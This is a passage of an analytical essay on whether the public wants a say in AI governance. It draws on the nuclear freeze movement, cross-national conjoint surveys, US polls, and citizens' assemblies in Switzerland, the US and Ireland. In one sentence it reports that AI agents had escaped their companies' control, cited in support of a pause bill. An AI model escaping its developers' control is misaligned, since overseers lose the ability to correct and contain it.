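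The freeze was also mutual, since the United States would stop only if the Soviet Union did. This addressed the most common objection to the proposal. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause American development at once and then seek agreements with other countries. Casar wants agreements like those of the Cold War, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, and has acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. A pause that began only when China accepted the same rule would address that objection, but it might never begin.

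Forsberg was as much an expert as the scientists who signed the superintelligence statement, so expert leadership does not by itself keep a movement small. The difference was that Quakers, other peace groups and local doctors took up the freeze, and they already had offices, meeting halls and mailing lists. The Catholic bishops of the United States called for a halt to new nuclear weapons in a pastoral letter on 3 May 1983, the day before the House vote, and priests could discuss it with their parishioners on Sunday. Some faith leaders have signed the superintelligence statement, but their signatures do not mean that their congregations will join the campaign.

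AI campaigners are beginning to find similar partners. Extinction Rebellion brought experienced protesters to the December march in London. Parents' groups and opponents of data centres could bring many more, although both would want something in return. Parents who join to keep chatbots out of schools may not stay for a campaign about training runs.

Recent events have also made some of the danger visible. Sanders built much of the case for the bill on AI agents that had escaped their companies' control. These incidents are more convincing than a thought experiment, but they have mostly harmed computer systems, and a break-in at a company does not frighten people as a mushroom cloud does. A worse accident might change this quickly, but campaigners cannot plan for one.

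Of the freeze movement's tactics, ballot questions would be the easiest for the campaign against superintelligence to copy. In Massachusetts, 1,200 signatures are enough to put an advisory question before the voters of a state senate district, the route that Kehler used in 1980. PauseAI's rally in London may have drawn nearly that many people. A question on pausing advanced AI could go before voters at the 2028 state election, and the result would show how people vote on a national limit when no building, water supply or electricity bill is involved.

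## Whom the public wants to decide

Few people have marched, petitioned or voted for a national limit on AI, but that does not show that they consent to officials settling the matter with experts and companies. The managers in Culpepper's study also met little resistance, mainly because few voters were following the subject. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons argued that silence counts as consent only if people know that a decision is under way, have a reasonable chance to object, and can do so without great difficulty or harm. Decisions about compute rules have often not met these conditions. Most Californians had probably never heard of SB 1047, and the Trump administration would not publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Studies in which people say who should decide are better evidence of what they want.

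### Nine choices in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used a conjoint experiment, the method Bechtel and Scheve had applied to climate agreements. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random so that they could measure the effect of each one separately. Each respondent chose one proposal from each of nine pairs, three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare.

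People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. They preferred rules written by government to rules written by firms by only about three percentage points, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin.

In three pairs out of seven, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time:

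0.50 + 0.0625 ÷ (4/7) = about 0.61

The same calculation for who writes the rules gives government about 52.5%, barely better than a coin toss.

The results varied a lot between countries. The table shows the gaps in percentage points. A minus sign means people leaned the other way, and figures in brackets are small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
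|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government, though people in an autocracy may be wary of telling a survey anything else. China and the United States were the only countries without a clear preference for international rules, and an international compute cap would need both of them to take part.

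Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which emphasises innovation and self-regulation by companies, is out of step with what people want, including Americans. Their evidence for this is strong on safety, but it does not show much opposition to self-regulation. Americans preferred to have government rather than companies write the rules by less than three points.

Respondents may not have had much of an opinion on who should write the rules before the survey. The preference for government was three to four points stronger in the second and third sets of choices than in the first, which implies that it was close to zero at the start. People also chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time. A proposal's position therefore mattered almost as much as whether it aimed at safety, and about four times as much as who would write the rules. Randomisation keeps this habit from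 biasing the results, but the habit suggests that many people chose without much thought.

Respondents also rated each proposal from 1 to 7. The least popular combination, national rules written by firms to promote innovation, still scored about 4.5, and the most popular scored about 4.8. This mild approval of every proposal is weak evidence of public consent, because respondents could not choose rules written by independent scientists or rules that citizens would vote on. No proposal mentioned compute or cost, so the experiment does not show whom people would trust to set a compute cap or what they would pay for one.

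### Well-off professionals and elected officials

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these. The elite respondents' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger.

The elite respondents were well-off professionals, not decision-makers, so a successful dentist would qualify. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and part of the difference may come from where the respondents lived. In the samples, 48% of Indians and 35% of Chinese had high incomes, compared with about 13% of Germans, Britons and Americans. The elite group therefore probably included many people from the two countries where respondents cared least about safety, one of which had the strongest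 preference for government. The published comparison pools all seven countries and reports no adjustment for country.

*Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys in which American county, city and township officials answered similar questions in 2022 and 2023. In 2023, 74% thought AI should be regulated, up from 56% in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. But 52% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so leaving AI to elected officials is not the same as leaving it to experts. 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any such decisions in the next few years.

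### Whom people trust with AI

Americans often agree that someone should oversee AI but disagree about who. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or higher. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, more people chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Those who did choose an institution most often chose partnerships between several countries or between government and business.

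Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is probably right for some people, but others may have distrusted every option. Richer people were more willing to choose an institution. People in households earning $100,000 or more had about three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" as people in households earning under $25,000. Poorer respondents may have thought about the question less, or had less reason to believe that any of these institutions would look after them.

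Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. Balara reports that 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The three government options together had 61%, so the industry came first only because supporters of government were split among them. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% wanted the federal government to lead.

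It is still surprising that more than a quarter of voters would let the industry oversee itself. In a 2023 poll cited by Dreksler and colleagues, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to do so. People agree too readily with statements of this kind, but the margin is very large. Some voters may distrust the companies and still think that nobody else understands the technology. That would fit with another 2023 finding, that 63% of Americans said government regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them.

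People trusted scientists much more than technology companies in the one recent survey here that asked about scientists. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland, of whom 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was 42% for the Swiss authorities, 10% for technology companies such as Google and OpenAI, and about 2% for social media companies. Trust in universities may be overstated because EPFL is a university and only about a tenth of the people it wrote to replied.

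The same respondents trusted scientists to build AI, and trusted universities more than officials, but more of them wanted the government in charge of AI than wanted independent bodies. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees and non-profits, and 27% did not know.

### The poll for Who Decides

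In September 2026 pollsters asked 1,502 registered voters more directly whether the public should have a say. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development*, an article for the news site Semafor, that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters cared about.

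The poll was for Who Decides, a non-profit that Alex Bores launched after losing the primary in Manhattan, and the group would welcome a finding that people want the public to decide. Comparing the public with billionaires also favoured that answer, because people would prefer almost anyone to a billionaire. A choice between the public and a panel of independent scientists would have been a much better test of whether people want to decide for themselves. Bores told Fortune that "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs".

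It is also unclear whether voters who want the public to decide have in mind a referendum, a public hearing or simply a Congress that listens. Gioino (2026), in *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*, reports that Who Decides had raised $10 million and hoped to have $30 million by 2028. It planned to work through organisations already active in 11 battleground states and help them develop a shared agenda. Bores also said that seven major presidential candidates had been in touch. This could give voters a clearer choice in 2028, but advocacy groups and candidates would write most of the options.

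### Forty citizens and twenty proposals

A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people a larger part in writing the options. Organisers choose a small group partly by lot, give them time to study a subject, and ask for their recommendations. The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva held one on AI over two weekends in November 2025.

Organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who answered the survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days, and a weighted lottery chose 40 of them to reflect the region's mix of ages, sexes, education and political views. The volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have degrees. The lottery corrected for that, but it could only choose from the 2.5% of people contacted who would give up two weekends to discuss AI.

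Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, explained how AI works and what it takes to develop it, including computing power and energy. Two members of the Swiss parliament discussed regulation, data security and the country's dependence on foreign technology. Participants then questioned experts, chose five main issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit ethical practice, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

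After four days of study and a briefing on computing power, the participants made 20 proposals, none of which would cap training compute or stop a company from releasing a model. They did call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself, and in the earlier survey 63% had been very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Part of the reason they proposed no compute limit may be that Switzerland has no leading AI developer to restrict.

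The 39 participants who completed an exit questionnaire left with a more favourable view of AI on average, whereas the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk had become more worried. The speakers probably influenced the direction of both shifts. The Swiss participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they may still have adopted some of its priorities, since one of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among the suggested recipients.

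The Swiss government did not ask for the assembly. EPFL AI Center offers the proposals as a basis for further debate and does not mention any authority promising to adopt them or reply.

### Who acts on what citizens recommend

*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a larger exercise that Stanford ran in October 2025. It was a deliberative poll, in which people answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small groups and then answer the survey again. The poll involved 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. Unlike the Swiss assembly, it had control groups, of 273 and 67 people, who did not take part in the discussions, so researchers could separate the effect of deliberation from changes that would have happened anyway.

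The participants discussed Colorado's 2024 law on AI systems that help make decisions about matters such as jobs, health care and housing. The law regulates how companies use AI, not how much compute goes into a model. In March 2026, a working group that included the head of the state Chamber of Commerce unanimously backed a revised version, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. Any influence the deliberative poll had on this agreement appears to be undocumented.

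Companies can act on such exercises faster than legislatures can. In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents, with AI companies as partners. According to the lab, the forum lets companies draw on considered public views when they develop products. But the companies are free to ignore any advice they dislike.

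Ireland has gone further than most countries in linking citizens' assemblies to political decisions. One assembly recommended legal abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change the following year. An Irish parliamentary committee has now proposed an assembly on AI twice, first among the 85 recommendations of its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, and again in its second report in June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair, who belongs to a governing party, was still urging the government to set it up.

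There is less sign of popular demand for an assembly in Britain. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly on AI and society. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records that a petition for a binding assembly closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, when it needed 10,000 to get a reply from the British government. Anyone can start a petition, and most people never heard of this one, but even a modest organised campaign could have found more than 85 supporters.

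### Trusting experts or seeing no way to be heard

This evidence may mean that people stay out because they are content to leave AI to those who understand it. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that many Americans do not want to be more involved in politics and would rather leave decisions to capable people who have nothing to gain from them.

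Some findings on AI fit this well. The Swiss trusted universities more than any other institution. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were more likely to rely on the companies for guidance on its development. After the government withdrew Fable 5, most Americans told Verasight they did not know enough to say whose judgement of the model they trusted more. That is a sensible answer to a technical question, and someone who gives it might leave the matter to specialists.

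However, trust in government does not explain why people want AI regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who trusted their government were no more likely to support regulation than people who did not.

The other interpretation is that people would take part if they thought anyone would listen. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, a median of 74% across 24 countries said that elected officials did not care what people like them thought. Michael Neblo and colleagues tested Hibbing and Theiss-Morse's argument in "Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?" (2010) and found that many of the people most put off by ordinary politics were especially willing to join discussions with their representatives. In Switzerland, 24% of survey respondents offered four days of their time for an assembly with no formal power.

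The votes on data centres are the best evidence for this view. Residents of towns such as Port Washington could force a public vote with about a thousand signatures or fewer, and they did so. Americans who want to change how much compute a developer uses have no comparable route. Even a large majority may not get Congress to act, as Gioino's comparison with gun control illustrates. Close to 90% of Americans in both parties support background checks, but Congress has rarely acted on guns.

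Lack of opportunity doesn't fully explain why people are quiet about AI, though. Signing the British petition was easy, and hardly anyone did. AI also ranked last among 13 issues in the poll that found voters wanting a say. Many people are probably quiet because they care more about other things, not because they have decided to trust the experts or given up on being heard.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also thought people wanted to get involved mainly when they suspected that those in charge were serving themselves. This fits AI better than simple trust in experts does, because many of the experts on frontier models work for the companies that sell them, and only 10% of the Swiss respondents had high trust in such companies to handle AI responsibly. People may be willing to leave the details of a compute cap to independent scientists but not to the developers it would bind. If so, the public's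 silence is a poor reason to let those developers write the rules.
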